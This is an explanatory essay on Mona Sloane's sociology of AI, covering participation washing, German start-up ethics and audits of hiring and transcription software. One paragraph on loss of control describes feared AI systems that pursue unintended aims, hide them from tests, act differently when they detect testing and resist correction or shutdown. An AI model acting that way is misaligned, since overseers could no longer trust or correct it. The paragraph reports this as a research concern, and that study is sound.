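# Mona Sloane on participation washing and AI accountability

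## Who is Mona Sloane, and what does a sociologist look for in AI?

Mona Sloane is a sociologist at the University of Virginia who studies how people design, use and govern artificial intelligence (AI). She is best known for warning, with three co-authors in 2020, that AI developers can use public "participation" as a cover for unpaid labour or empty consultation. She also studies hiring software and how to audit it. Her first book, *Predicted*, came out in May 2026, according to her page at Public Books, a magazine whose technology section she edits.

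Sloane took her doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2017. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists early work on interior design, social housing and street lighting, including a 2016 Guardian article titled "Darkness is a Luxury not Granted to Britain's Council Estates". She brought the same interest in who gains and who loses from design decisions to her work on AI. From 2018 she held a series of posts at New York University, and from 2020 to 2022 she was also a postdoctoral researcher at the AI centre in Tübingen, Germany. Since 2023 she has been at the University of Virginia, where she is an assistant professor of data science and media studies and runs Sloane Lab. The university's School of Data Science describes the lab as doing empirical research on what technology means for the organisation of social life.

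*Sociotechnical* is the central term in this work. Studying AI as sociotechnical means treating the software, the people who make and use it, the institutions around them and the assumptions they bring as one system. Sloane did not coin the term, and many sociologists use it. *A Sociology of Artificial Intelligence* (Joyce and Cruz, 2024) collects articles under it on subjects from medicine to work.

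A hypothetical example shows what the word adds. Two companies buy the same hiring tool, which ranks 200 applications. At the first company, the recruiter treats the ranking as a suggestion. She starts at the top but also opens files further down, and she phones the applicant ranked 140th because she knows the small firm where he trained. At the second, a recruiter with forty vacancies to fill interviews the top ten and rejects everyone else unread. Now suppose the tool marks people down for a gap in employment. Some applicants at the first company get a little less attention as a result, but at the second the flaw determines who gets an interview, and it will go unnoticed because the recruiter never opens the files that would reveal it.

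An engineer who tests only the code will give both companies the same report. A sociologist will also want to know how many vacancies the hurried recruiter carries, what the vendor told him a score means, and who decided that a career gap was a bad sign. Anyone can rerun the engineer's test in an afternoon, but studying how forty offices use the code takes months, and the findings may not apply to other offices.

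### Ethics principles and inequality

Sloane turned to AI when governments and companies were quickly writing ethics principles. Britain had announced a new Centre for Data Ethics as part of a £1 billion AI deal, the AI company DeepMind had opened an ethics unit, and the European Commission had just appointed an expert group to draft guidelines. In July 2018, Sloane argued in *Making artificial intelligence socially just*, an essay for an LSE blog, that these efforts would not be enough.

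Part of her complaint was that the word "bias" is ambiguous. In machine learning, she pointed out, it means that data diverge systematically from the population they should represent, while in law it means that a decision-maker leans for or against one party. An engineer and a judge can therefore agree that bias must be eliminated but mean different things by it.

The larger complaint was that people can discuss "ethics" and "bias" at length without mentioning the history of unequal power that skewed the data. If a company has hired few women for thirty years, an engineer can rebalance the records before training a model on them, and the model may well improve. But the reasons the company hired few women remain, and they will shape how managers use the model's advice. Sloane's idea of inequality also included things no dataset would reveal, such as the working conditions in AI-related manufacturing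 and the concentration of expertise in a handful of countries.

One of the essay's headings became the title of a conference paper, *Inequality Is the Name of the Game* (Sloane, 2019). In it, Sloane called the enthusiasm for ethics as a cure for algorithmic discrimination a "smokescreen" for business as usual. She proposed treating such discrimination as a matter of social inequality, and drew on three lines of research. Work on data classification examines the categories into which people are sorted and who defines them. Work on human agency in design starts from the fact that designers make choices and could make others. Work on intersectional inequality studies how disadvantages of race, class and gender overlap, so that a Black woman may face a problem that neither white women nor Black men face. She closed with practical steps for technology policy and computer science teaching. In *Co-Opt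 AI!*, a talk at Tübingen in May 2019, she tied AI discrimination to the social organisation of AI design.

There are two claims here, and they need different evidence. The first is that principles alone do not change how people build AI. This is because a principle such as "AI should be fair" does not specify who must act, how to test for fairness or what the penalty is for failing. Tech Policy Press' interview *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics* also argues that principles are vague, that nobody enforces them, and that developers carry on regardless.

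The smokescreen claim is stronger because it concerns the purpose of ethics talk, or at least its effect. To establish it, one would have to show that ethics talk displaced something better, most obviously law. Europe is an awkward case for a strong version of the claim, because ethics talk did not prevent legislation there. The European Commission asked its experts for ethics guidelines in 2018 and went on to propose the AI Act, a law with binding duties on risk assessment, documentation and human oversight. The ethics phase may have delayed the law or helped prepare for it.

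Many other sociologists share her focus on inequality. Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, observed that sociologists have long had more specific terms and theories for the issues raised in debates about AI bias. Solaroli and Garzonio (2026), in *A Sociological Eye on AI*, borrow the phrase "bias bias" from the scholar Lindgren, who used it to mean the habit of treating racism or sexism as a correctable technical glitch.

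A sceptic could reply that "social justice" is no more precise than "ethics", and will change just as little until someone spells out who must do what. The 2018 essay partly does this. It asks for social scientists on the bodies that make AI policy, research funding to match, openness about the data behind a system as well as its algorithm, public education that covers the politics of AI, and an impartial regulator. Some of this is a sociologist arguing for funding sociology, though that is no reason to dismiss it. Sloane also cited critics who expected the excitement over AI to cool into an "AI winter" before long, and asked what would remain afterwards. That winter did not come, but her argument about inequality did not depend on it, and the argument applies more widely now that more people use AI.

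*AI's Social Sciences Deficit* (2019), a short piece Sloane wrote with Emanuel Moss in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, makes clearer what she wanted social scientists to do. Sloane and Moss granted that AI keeps spam out of inboxes and improves the chances of catching cancer early. They also saw technologists turning to social scientists for help with harmful systems, under the name of ethics, safety or alignment (making AI act in accordance with human values). But they argued that technologists should make full use of the social sciences, not only quantitative methods. With the hiring tool, a survey can establish what share of recruiters overrule the ranking, but somebody has to sit with the others, or at least talk to them for an hour, to learn why they never do.

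### What German start-ups meant by "ethics"

In the 2018 essay, Sloane had described ethics and values as "something people do", rather than abstract concepts that an engineer could code into a machine. If so, a researcher can study how people do it. Sloane and Janina Zakrzewski, a colleague at Tübingen, set out to do this in *German AI Start-Ups and "AI Ethics"* (2022). They had conducted 64 interviews by December 2021. Founders and co-founders made up 64 per cent of the interviewees and employees 30 per cent; the few others represented start-up associations or accelerators. The researchers asked, among other things, how each person defined ethics and where in their company they would put sticky notes marked "ethics" if they had an endless supply.

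The paper covers the two most prominent of the ten principles that emerged. Sloane and Zakrzewski kept the German words because they think the history matters. *Mitbestimmung*, or co-determination, is the German practice of giving employees a say in running a company, and it is backed by laws dating to 1920. Most start-up staff have no union, but they still hold this idea and call it ethics.

For example, employees at a firm that used computer vision to improve industrial manufacturing wanted to be able to refuse military clients. Almost everyone in the study counted refusing military work as ethics. Management set up an "ethics council" of three: an employee, a doctoral candidate who was not on the payroll, and a student. The council surveyed the staff about what mattered to them and turned the answers into a spreadsheet. Employees then scored each prospective client or project, and the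 firm compared the average score with preset thresholds. Projects with low scores could go ahead, those just over the threshold went to the council for discussion, and senior managers rejected the extreme cases outright.

The founders still effectively made every decision. Someone at the firm also frankly explained the commercial reason for the scheme, saying that the company needed talented young people who would accept lower pay, so it offered them a good environment, with free beer after work, cereal and a real say.

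*Verantwortung*, or responsibility, was a looser concept, meaning that everyone should speak up when something seemed wrong. In some start-ups, employees met over lunch or cooked together after work and discussed problems such as the risk that a sensor-controlled door might injure someone. Their points were then shared in a company newsletter. Another start-up let a volunteer group write its ethics strategy during working hours. One member said the volunteers came largely from groups that AI is more likely to harm, such as women and queer people. Responsibility also helped the business by reassuring clients who did not understand the technology they were buying.

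Sloane and Zakrzewski conclude that ethics in these firms served business needs, including recruitment, cohesion, compliance with data protection law and marketing, and was not altruism. That only partly fits the sceptical view of 2019. The scoring scheme mostly changed *whom* the company worked for and not how it designed its product, which is roughly what one would expect if ethics talk doesn't affect how people build AI. But turning away paying customers costs money, and the worry about the door did reach the people who could act on it, so "smokescreen" seems too strong a word for either.

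These findings may not generalize well. The researchers found participants through the German AI industry association, their university, event listings and personal contacts, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in ethics than most. The pandemic ruled out the visits they had planned, so they heard about practices but did not observe them. The sticky-note exercise was useful, but it also presumes that the company has some ethics to find. Sloane and Zakrzewski acknowledge the first two problems. They add that, as white, middle-class Germans with degrees from elite institutions, they resembled many of the founders, which may have made founders easier to reach and employees harder.

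The shortage of employees in the sample matters most for *Verantwortung*. A founder can sincerely believe that staff who raise concerns act as checks and balances on the firm. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied people who push for ethics inside technology companies and found that they, especially those from marginalised backgrounds, take on great personal risk when they raise problems. The same kinds of people had volunteered to write the ethics strategy in the German start-up, but a sample that is two-thirds founders cannot establish whether they felt safe.

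The paper's practical advice is to fit new safeguards to what a company already does and already means by ethics, because they "stick" better that way. A firm would first map its existing habits, then work out which of them a new tool could become part of. This is sensible, and much less critical of corporate ethics than the 2019 paper. The obvious weakness is that if ethics survives in a start-up because it helps with hiring and sales, a costly check that protects strangers and helps with neither has no existing habit to fit into. Sloane and Zakrzewski insist that they do not mean to excuse powerful people, and they leave developing and testing a usable version of the approach to later research.

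### From a deficit to an "era"

By 2025 sociologists were no longer scarce in this field. Sloane and the sociologist Jenny L. Davis edited a special issue of *Social Science Computer Review* on what is sociological about AI. Sloane's October 2025 CV lists a forthcoming article by the two of them in the journal, "Why AI Needs Sociology", which seems to have appeared as "AI's Sociological Era". The seven-page article at the front of the issue is best understood as the editors' case for a field. They put a common question to researchers who had been working apart. In the same issue, Baert and colleagues suggest that generative AI may unsettle sociology's own ideas about human agency.

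It may be a little early to speak of an "era", since Solaroli and Garzonio, who reviewed the literature of 2024 to 2026, found it fragmented and without a shared framework. Sociologists also disagree about what to do with AI. Nelson (2026), in *Field Theory*, separates three tasks: rethinking social theory in the light of AI, studying AI systems as objects, and using them as research tools. The Stone Center (2024), an inequality research centre in New York, reports a similar split between scholars who study AI's effects on society and computational sociologists who use it in their research. Sloane mainly studies AI systems as objects.

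### Present harms and loss of control

In 2019, Sloane and Moss wrote about technologists who wanted help with "ethics or safety". The two words have since come to stand for different groups of researchers, though the labels can mislead. Sloane criticizes ethics *principles*, but most people would place her in AI ethics, meaning research on the harm AI does now and who bears it, such as job applicants who never got an interview or workers under automated surveillance.

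Many AI safety researchers concentrate on loss of control. They worry that developers will build systems that plan and act on their own, surpass people in most fields, and pursue aims nobody intended. Tests might not reveal those aims, and by the time they showed, people might be unable to correct the system or switch it off. Researchers already study early forms of the problem in existing models, for instance by checking whether a model behaves differently when it can detect that it is being tested. Those who study present harms also consider the future, since a hiring system that a thousand employers adopt this year will be hard to remove in ten years.

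The two groups disagree about what deserves attention first. Someone who thinks AI will probably escape human control within a few years will put that ahead of biased hiring, even if they also object to biased hiring. Someone who locates the danger in the institutions that deploy AI will answer that this ordering keeps postponing help for the people AI is already harming, and leaves the institutions as they are. Better evidence about how fast AI is advancing could narrow the disagreement, but part of it is about how to weigh a certain harm against an uncertain and much larger one. In practice, the two groups' interests overlap more than the dispute suggests. For example, whether an employee can safely object to a product matters for a hiring tool, and at least as much in a laboratory that is deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

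Sloane belongs with the researchers who study present harm and inequality, though she has also worked on AI risk management, co-chairing a National Academies workshop on its human and organisational factors. In its article on *Predicted*, the University of Virginia School of Data Science reports that she is concerned about the use of prediction to organise society, not the rise of intelligent machines.

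## What is participation washing, and does the argument hold?

Participation washing means calling something participation when the organisers want only people's labour or approval and give them no real say. It can be hard to recognise. At the German start-up where employees scored prospective clients, for example, the scoring gave staff some influence and helped the firm recruit, but the founders kept the final decision.

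Sloane had taken up the general problem before that study. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) addressed researchers who hoped to make machine learning fairer by making it more participatory. Sloane wrote it with Laura Forlano, Emanuel Moss and Olaitan Awomolo, and all four contributed equally. They thought the aim honourable but expected people to use the word "participation" to cover a good deal of exploitation. A later version (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022) kept the title and most of the text but sharpened several claims. Sloane also repeated the warning for a wider readership in MIT Technology Review in August 2020, and returned to participation in a 2024 commentary in Big Data & Society.

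### From Scandinavian workplaces to corporate workshops

In participatory design, the people who will use a technology help design it. The tradition began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, and Gautam (2024) traces it to workers who wanted more control as employers brought in new technology. Workers and designers would learn from each other and imagine other ways to organize the work. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes one branch, the collective resource approach, which helped unions negotiate with employers over technology. Workers in these projects who lost an argument with the designer could still take it to their union.

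Large American office technology companies adopted participatory methods in the 1970s and 80s for a different reason, which was to make better products sooner and at lower cost. Users could tell them what was wrong with a design, and that helped the companies whether or not the users gained anything.

Sloane and her co-authors base their warning on fields that have long used participation. International development agencies have used it to overcome local resistance to their schemes. Companies invite users to "co-creation" sessions and get product ideas from them. In urban planning, a consultation can make a plan seem legitimate even though it treats residents unjustly. Birhane and colleagues give an earlier example from British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s, when administrators governed through local chiefs and claimed that this made their rule legitimate.

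In 1969 the policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked kinds of citizen participation by how much power they gave citizens, on a ladder from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. The research institute Data & Society (2023) also cites the scholar Alex Ahmed's warning that giving people a symbolic say can defuse dissent. For example, tenants who spend three evenings in a landlord's workshops have three fewer evenings to organise, and the landlord can tell the council that he consulted them.

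### Work, consultation and justice

Sloane and her co-authors divide participation in ML into work, consultation and justice, and propose a remedy for each.

Participation as work is mostly invisible. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind much of modern image recognition, depended on hundreds of thousands of people who took the pictures and on workers who labelled them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Birhane and colleagues put the number of workers at more than 49,000, in 167 countries. Web users do similar work without pay when they pick out the traffic lights in a reCAPTCHA, the test websites use to keep out bots, or when their phones report their movements to Google Maps. Sloane and colleagues also count it as work when a nurse copes with a badly integrated device or an employee apologises for a chatbot.

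For all of this, they want companies to ask for consent, offer an alternative and pay those who agree. They suggest a banner on Wikipedia or Google Maps explaining when data are used for training, an alternative to reCAPTCHA, and fair pay for hidden workers. Some of this is easy. The banner would suit Google Maps better than Wikipedia, because one company collects the Maps data and knows what it does with them, while Wikipedia's volunteers cannot know who will train on their articles.

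Consultation, such as a workshop, a hackathon or an online call for ideas, is the form of participation most people would recognise. It is usually short and run from the top. Companies avoid longer partnerships because of cost or worries about intellectual property, and experts often do not know how to run a good process or whom to invite. A developer who holds a workshop because the city requires one for a building permit has no particular reason to listen to the participants. The proposed remedy is to design each consultation for its setting, check that it reaches the right people, let marginalised groups help to design the system, and document what happened.

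Sloane and her co-authors use the category of justice for long-term partnerships in which designers work *with* people and share control. The category includes research that communities direct themselves, design led by disabled people, and resistance, such as that of the Brooklyn tenants who fought their landlord's plan for facial recognition. Here they ask for openness, real sharing of knowledge, and candour about the tensions. They warn that a company that borrows the language of justice without the practice will only co-opt it, and they compare this with the "ethical AI" that Sloane had already criticised.

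They also proposed a searchable database of design failures, especially failures of participation, covering all sectors and cross-referenced to issues such as race and class. It would record what went wrong and who was absent. Two years later, the 2022 version still presented the database as something to develop.

### Why participation does not spread as cheaply as software

The central argument starts from the claim that participation is specific to a setting. People in a workshop know their own ward, school or street, and what they contribute applies to that place. ML companies, however, make their money through what Sloane and colleagues call context-independent scalability, which means selling one product in many settings at little extra cost and without adapting it to each. A company may therefore pay for consultation early, when it helps to get the product right, and then expect to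 sell the product elsewhere without paying for more consultation. As it spreads, the early consultation covers less and less of what the product does. Participation keeps its value only if someone funds it again in each new setting.

Suppose a company spends £100,000 on designing a warning tool with one hospital. Patients explain that many of them miss appointments because the bus is unreliable, so the designers stop treating a missed appointment as a sign of a careless patient. The nurses ask for alerts to go to the senior nurse on the ward. The tool works well, and soon fifty hospitals have it, including the first. At the twelfth, no senior nurse works nights, so nobody sees the alerts sent then. At the thirtieth, the buses are reliable and missed appointments do predict trouble, but the tool ignores them.

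The original consultation cost £2,000 per hospital when spread over fifty hospitals, and that figure falls with every sale. Repeating it at all fifty would cost £5 million, or £100,000 per hospital however many buy the tool, so a company that wants to scale will resist it. A smaller round at £15,000 in each of the other 49 hospitals would bring the total to £835,000, or £16,700 per hospital. Whether that is affordable depends on the price of the tool and on whether buyers insist on the consultation.

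Users in the later hospitals will still take part, but in a different way. Nurses at the twelfth will complain about missed alerts, and the company may use their complaints to correct the software. Sloane and her co-authors point out that models which travel need new data and corrections, and that users often supply them or bear the errors. In effect, the first hospital got consultation and the twelfth got unpaid work. I think this is the best part of the argument,

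 because it connects two forms of participation that otherwise look like separate entries on a list.

It is less clear how much value the early consultation loses. Some of what people say in one place holds in others. If nurses at the first hospital find the wording of an alert confusing, nurses elsewhere probably will too. The loss depends on how much the settings differ, and Sloane and her co-authors did not measure it by following a real product across settings. They allow that a product could scale and still maintain meaningful partnerships if its makers budgeted for them, so the obstacle here is money.

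### Is data work without consent "participation"?

The 2022 version added a case about collecting face images. Critics had complained that image datasets contained too few people from minority groups, making the resulting systems less accurate for them. Google then sent contractors into the streets to collect selfies from members of those groups, who received small rewards for signing consent forms. Sloane and her co-authors object that people in such projects often get partial or deceptive information and cannot easily refuse the money.

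The case is a problem for the paper's own remedy. Google's contractors nominally did what the 2020 version called for by obtaining consent and paying people. If that was still exploitation, consent and payment are not enough, and the remedy also needs honest information and people who can afford to say no. The 2022 version left the remedy almost unchanged.

It also gave a fuller reason for calling data work participation. ML depends on close, detailed knowledge of people, as participatory research does, and a researcher who gets that close to a community owes it something. Calling labellers and web users participants is meant to show that the people who build ML systems owe them something too.

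Birhane and colleagues hold that people participate only if they know they are doing so, and that nobody should confuse participation with labour or consultation. That would exclude much of what Sloane and her co-authors describe. Later writers citing the same paper have adopted both broad and narrow definitions. Partnership on AI's *Guiding Principles for Ethical Participatory Engagement* define participation as any direct or indirect contribution to an AI system, whereas Bondre says that labour relabelled as community engagement is not meaningful participation.

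It seems better to use "participation" only when people have a say. If labelling photographs without a say already counts, a company that calls it participation is telling the truth, and it is hard to explain what makes the claim participation washing. The argument needs both senses of the word, taking part and having a say, and it works when the reader keeps them separate. Whichever sense we use, the company owes labellers fair pay because they did the work.

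### Justice that "appears impossible"

Sloane and her co-authors ask for participation as justice to be genuine and long term. They also write that it "appears impossible" to design genuinely just products in corporate ML. In the 2022 version, they tied this claim more clearly to corporate environments, but warned that something similar can happen in the public sector. They added that participation is "necessarily extractive" at the level of ML design, development and deployment, though Sloane later had doubts about this.

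Read together as a rule about language, the two statements are consistent and useful, since a company that cannot share control should not call its workshop design justice. As a claim about what companies can do, "impossible" needs more support than a reference to the logic of capitalism, and the paper examines no company that tried and failed. German co-determination law obliges companies to give employees a say, and they still operate as companies. It is also hard to see what the proposed consent forms, budgets and partnerships would achieve if participation is *necessarily* extractive.

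Birhane and her co-authors, six of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, were more hopeful. They wanted participation to grow, and described projects in which communities had real control. In one, more than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves online as part of the Masakhane community to build machine translation for African languages. Nobody needed a qualification to join, members voted on meeting agendas, and people moved between collecting sentences and building models. The group produced 46 benchmarks for translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English.

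In the other, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They then refused to share the recordings with companies, and insisted that Māori people build anything that used them and be the first to benefit.

Both cases counter the claim that participation in ML cannot be just, but neither took place inside a company. The Māori project kept control by excluding companies, and Birhane and her co-authors worried that companies would profit from Masakhane's open data without helping its members. Their third case, a set of templates for documenting datasets, gave participants fixed roles and little or no room to question what the data were for. Their hopeful reply therefore leaves most of the pessimists' argument about corporate ML unanswered. They also argue that participation run by a private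 body cannot replace democratic government, a limit the pessimists had not stressed.

### What companies and researchers did with the input

Two studies from 2023 describe practice in the first years after the warning. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine practitioners at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They found piecemeal efforts that gave participants no power to decide and had little lasting effect on the companies. Interviewees mentioned consultation most often, generally with outside experts rather than the public. One practitioner recalled an instruction to go back to participants and "get a different answer". Two used the term "participation washing" themselves, so the warning had at least reached people inside the industry.

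Twelve interviews cannot represent an industry, and confidentiality may have hidden good projects as well as bad ones. But most of the interviewees already had an interest in participation, and even they could describe few examples. They also said that companies had little incentive to publish what they learned, and one thought the details might count as intellectual property. These obstacles would make it hard to fill a database of failures.

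The interviews support the first step of the argument about scale. Practitioners found it easier to get useful comments on a product with a specific use than on a general-purpose model. One had gathered members of the public to discuss AI models at a high level, but the company saw no useful result. A general-purpose system presents this difficulty even before its first sale, because it has no specific initial setting, such as a hospital, in which to consult people.

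Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, looked at 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of their authors. The numbers show where participants had influence:

| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Shape the user interface | 80 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
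| Comment on the model, its features or its goals | 8 |
| Stay involved throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out AI as the solution | 0 |

The zero is partly due to the sample, since a project that had dropped AI would not have appeared among AI projects. Still, none of these participants had the option that the Brooklyn tenants wanted. The researchers were often unhappy about the limits and blamed deadlines, funding and managers. One admitted that "participatory" could mean two hours, but thought that was better than nothing. That defence is fair if the two hours change something and the researcher reports that participation lasted only two hours.

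By 2025, at least one leading company was collecting public input through a formal process. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a later exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and found that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

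Staff and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. By the company's own account, public input changed its rules, so "no real say" would be too harsh a description, but the process was still consultation. OpenAI chose the prompts, participants did not review the Spec itself, and the company made the final decisions internally without checking the final proposals with participants. It also said that changes were less likely at the higher levels of the rules. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described continuing investment in this kind of public feedback.

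OpenAI acknowledged most of these limits, and one of them bears directly on the 2020 argument. The company tried two ways of turning people's answers into rules. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. In the other, a model did this automatically. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But OpenAI expected the researcher's method to work badly as the number of participants grew, because a person has to read the responses.

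## What should an AI audit examine?

Sloane worried that companies could use the word "audit", much like "participation", to promise accountability while meaning very little by it. An algorithmic audit is an examination of an automated system against stated criteria, by its maker or by outsiders. Start-ups were selling such audits by 2021, and Sloane objected in *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap* that nobody had clearly defined them. At worst, she wrote, audits could legitimise technologies "that shouldn't even exist because they are based on dangerous pseudoscience".

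A hiring tool might, for example, rate applicants' honesty from the size of their pupils in a video interview. An auditor checks whether it favours men over women and correctly reports that it does not. The vendor can now advertise the tool as audited. But a tool that chose applicants at random would pass the same audit, because over enough applicants it would select men and women at about the same rate.

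### The socio-technical matrix

*A Silicon Valley Love Triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2021) sets out what a fuller audit of hiring software would cover. Its main tool is the socio-technical matrix, a seven-part template that Sloane designed. One of the paper's examples is Humantic, a product that infers an applicant's personality from text.

| Part of the matrix | Question for the auditor | Entry for Humantic |
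|---|---|---|
| Tool | What is it called? | Humantic |
| Funnel stage | Where in the hiring process does it operate? | Screening |
| Goal | What is it for? | Assessing personality |
| Data | What information does it use? | CV, LinkedIn profile, Twitter profile |
| Function | How does it work? | Profiles personality to match people to jobs |
| Assumption | Why should that help an employer? | Personality is a good predictor of job fit |
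| Epistemological roots | Where does the assumption come from, and who has criticised it? | Personality types: the idea that personality is stable over time and predicts performance |

An auditor can fill in the first three rows mostly from sales material. For data and function, the auditor needs to interview developers and, ideally, examine the model. For the last row, the auditor needs to do archival research or spend time among the people who build and use the tool. Sloane and her co-authors completed the table from public information and historical research. They thought existing audits might cover goal, data and function but generally skipped the rest.

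The last two rows bear on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. They can also lead to a test an outsider can run. If, according to the theory behind Humantic, personality changes little over time, one person's scores should not change much whether she sends her CV in March or April, as a PDF or a Word file. The auditor can submit the CV at both times and in both formats, then compare the scores.

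This seems a better use of a tool's history than treating it as proof of whether the tool works. The same paper traces Pymetrics, which screened applicants through games, to eugenics through the idea that ability is innate and that testing can reveal it. That history is a good reason to examine the product closely, and perhaps to check first how it treats disabled applicants. But it does not establish whether people who score well in the games do the job well, which an employer could find out by comparing scores with later performance. The paper also traces a coding exercise to vocational aptitude testing, which is a respectable origin, but a particular exercise could still be useless. Sloane and her co-authors allow that an audit may find the underlying concept sound.

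### How a fair tool can produce an unfair shortlist

Employers usually use several hiring tools in sequence. One program may find candidates, another rank their CVs and a third score their interviews, and each later one assesses only the people the previous one passed on. Sloane and colleagues describe a company that carefully corrects its CV ranker for gender bias after its outreach tool has already left out many women.

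Suppose 500 men and 500 women are equally qualified for a job. The outreach tool contacts 400 of the men but only 100 of the women, and everyone it contacts applies. The ranker then picks 10 per cent of the applicants from each group, or 40 men and 10 women.

Auditors often use the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The ranker selects 10 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women it ranks, so its ratio is 1.0, a perfect result. Yet women make up only 20 per cent of the shortlist. Over the whole process, 8 per cent of the men and 2 per cent of the women reached the shortlist, which gives a ratio of 0.25.

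The company cannot easily fix this at the ranking stage. To get 25 men and 25 women, the ranker would have to pick 6.25 per cent of the men who applied and 25 per cent of the women, and it would then fail its own audit for disadvantaging men. The fault is in the outreach tool, so somebody has to examine that tool. The matrix does not guarantee this, because it covers one tool at a time. An auditor who completed it only for the ranker would write "screening" under funnel stage and might never examine the outreach tool.

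*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited the whole process of matching candidates to vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency, covering about 497,000 pairings between 2017 and 2022. Men and women did equally well overall, but in the middle salary range women's ratio for reaching the shortlist was 0.786, just below the 0.8 that auditors commonly treat as a warning sign. Candidates aged 55 and over were missing from the process altogether, though they made up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. Because the search software never processed candidates of that age, an audit of the software alone could not have found it rejecting them.

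Galdón-Clavell runs an auditing firm and so stands to benefit from broader audits. A quarter of the records also lacked gender information. Still, the situation with the missing older workers is close to the one Sloane and her co-authors had imagined. The agency could not say how much the software contributed, because the vendor kept its matching logic secret.

### Two personality tests that changed their minds

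In *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (2022), Rhea, Markey and colleagues ran the kind of test the matrix suggests. Sloane was one of the seven authors, who also included an industrial psychologist and an investigative journalist. They audited Humantic AI and a rival, Crystal, for stability, meaning that the output should barely change when time passes or the input changes in irrelevant ways.

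They recruited 94 people, of whom 89 supplied a CV, 92 a LinkedIn profile and 32 a Twitter account. Both products scored people on the four DiSC traits (dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness). The DiSC website itself recommends against using the scores to screen applicants. Humantic also scored the "Big Five" traits, which psychologists have studied far more than DiSC.

The researchers scored each person twice, changing only one thing as far as possible, and correlated the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means both sets rank people in the same order, while a correlation near 0 means the first score is almost no help in predicting the second. They required at least 0.90 on every trait, a bare minimum that specialists in psychological testing advise for decisions about individuals. A product also failed if its scores for any trait were significantly higher or lower overall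 in one set than in the other.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the CV | Fail (0.82 to 0.92) | Pass (0.98 to 1.00) |
| LinkedIn address added to the CV | Not tested | Fail (0.08 to 0.69) |
| LinkedIn profile instead of CV | Fail (0.23 to 0.53) | Fail (as low as 0.09) |
| Nothing, scored again at once | Pass | Pass |
| Nothing, scored again after 31 days | Pass | Fail (0.96 to 1.00, but one trait shifted) |
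| LinkedIn profile seven to ten months later | Fail (0.53 to 0.87) | Fail (0.23 to 0.77) |
| Twitter account seven to nine months later | Not applicable | Pass |

Some of these failures are more serious than others. After 31 days, Humantic still ranked people in nearly the same order, and it failed because its openness scores had shifted as a group. People also edit their LinkedIn profiles over several months, so some change in those scores might be reasonable, although there should be little if personality is stable. The comparison between CVs and LinkedIn profiles is the most damaging result. Both vendors let employers rank candidates scored from a CV against candidates scored from a LinkedIn profile, but the correlation between Crystal's dominance scores from the two sources was 0.23.

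The team also discovered why a LinkedIn address affected Humantic's results so much. When a CV contained both an email address and a LinkedIn address, the software linked them permanently and took its information from LinkedIn. The researchers then submitted a page containing only the email address and got the same personality result. In one case, Humantic linked a participant's profile to the email address of one of the participant's references.

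The participants were young, with an average age of 26. If they were also unusually alike, that could have lowered the correlations, since small changes in score easily reorder similar people, but it would hardly bring one down to 0.09. A more important limitation is that the team did not examine who was hired, or the "match scores" that employers would probably look at first. The tests ran from November 2020 to September 2021, and either vendor may have rebuilt its models since.

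Stability is necessary for validity because if the same CV gets two quite different dominance scores, at least one of them is wrong. It is not sufficient, because software that set extraversion by the number of letters in a person's surname would pass every test in the table without measuring extraversion. In the journal version, *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) therefore state that they took the vendors' assumptions as given, and neither confirmed nor disputed that personality traits predict success at work. The audit could show that the products failed by their own standard, but a pass would have left most of the matrix's questions open.

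Psychologists have long checked tests for consistency, so designing the experiment probably did not require the matrix. But auditors of hiring software had concentrated on legal discrimination, and the matrix gave them a reason to check something else.

Sloane also worked on an audit of speech recognition in which a low average error rate hid a serious problem. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke, Sloane and three colleagues put 13,140 short recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's transcription software. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In 1.7 per cent of their recordings, Whisper added words that nobody had spoken, compared with 1.2 per cent for speakers without aphasia. About 38 per cent of these additions were harmful, such as those that introduced violence into an innocent story. The rates come from tests in 2023 and are not current,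 but they illustrate why an auditor should read the errors as well as count them.

### Access, skill and money

One week into the personality audit, Humantic noticed what the researchers were doing and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined so that they could stay independent, although collaborating might have let them see the data and the model.

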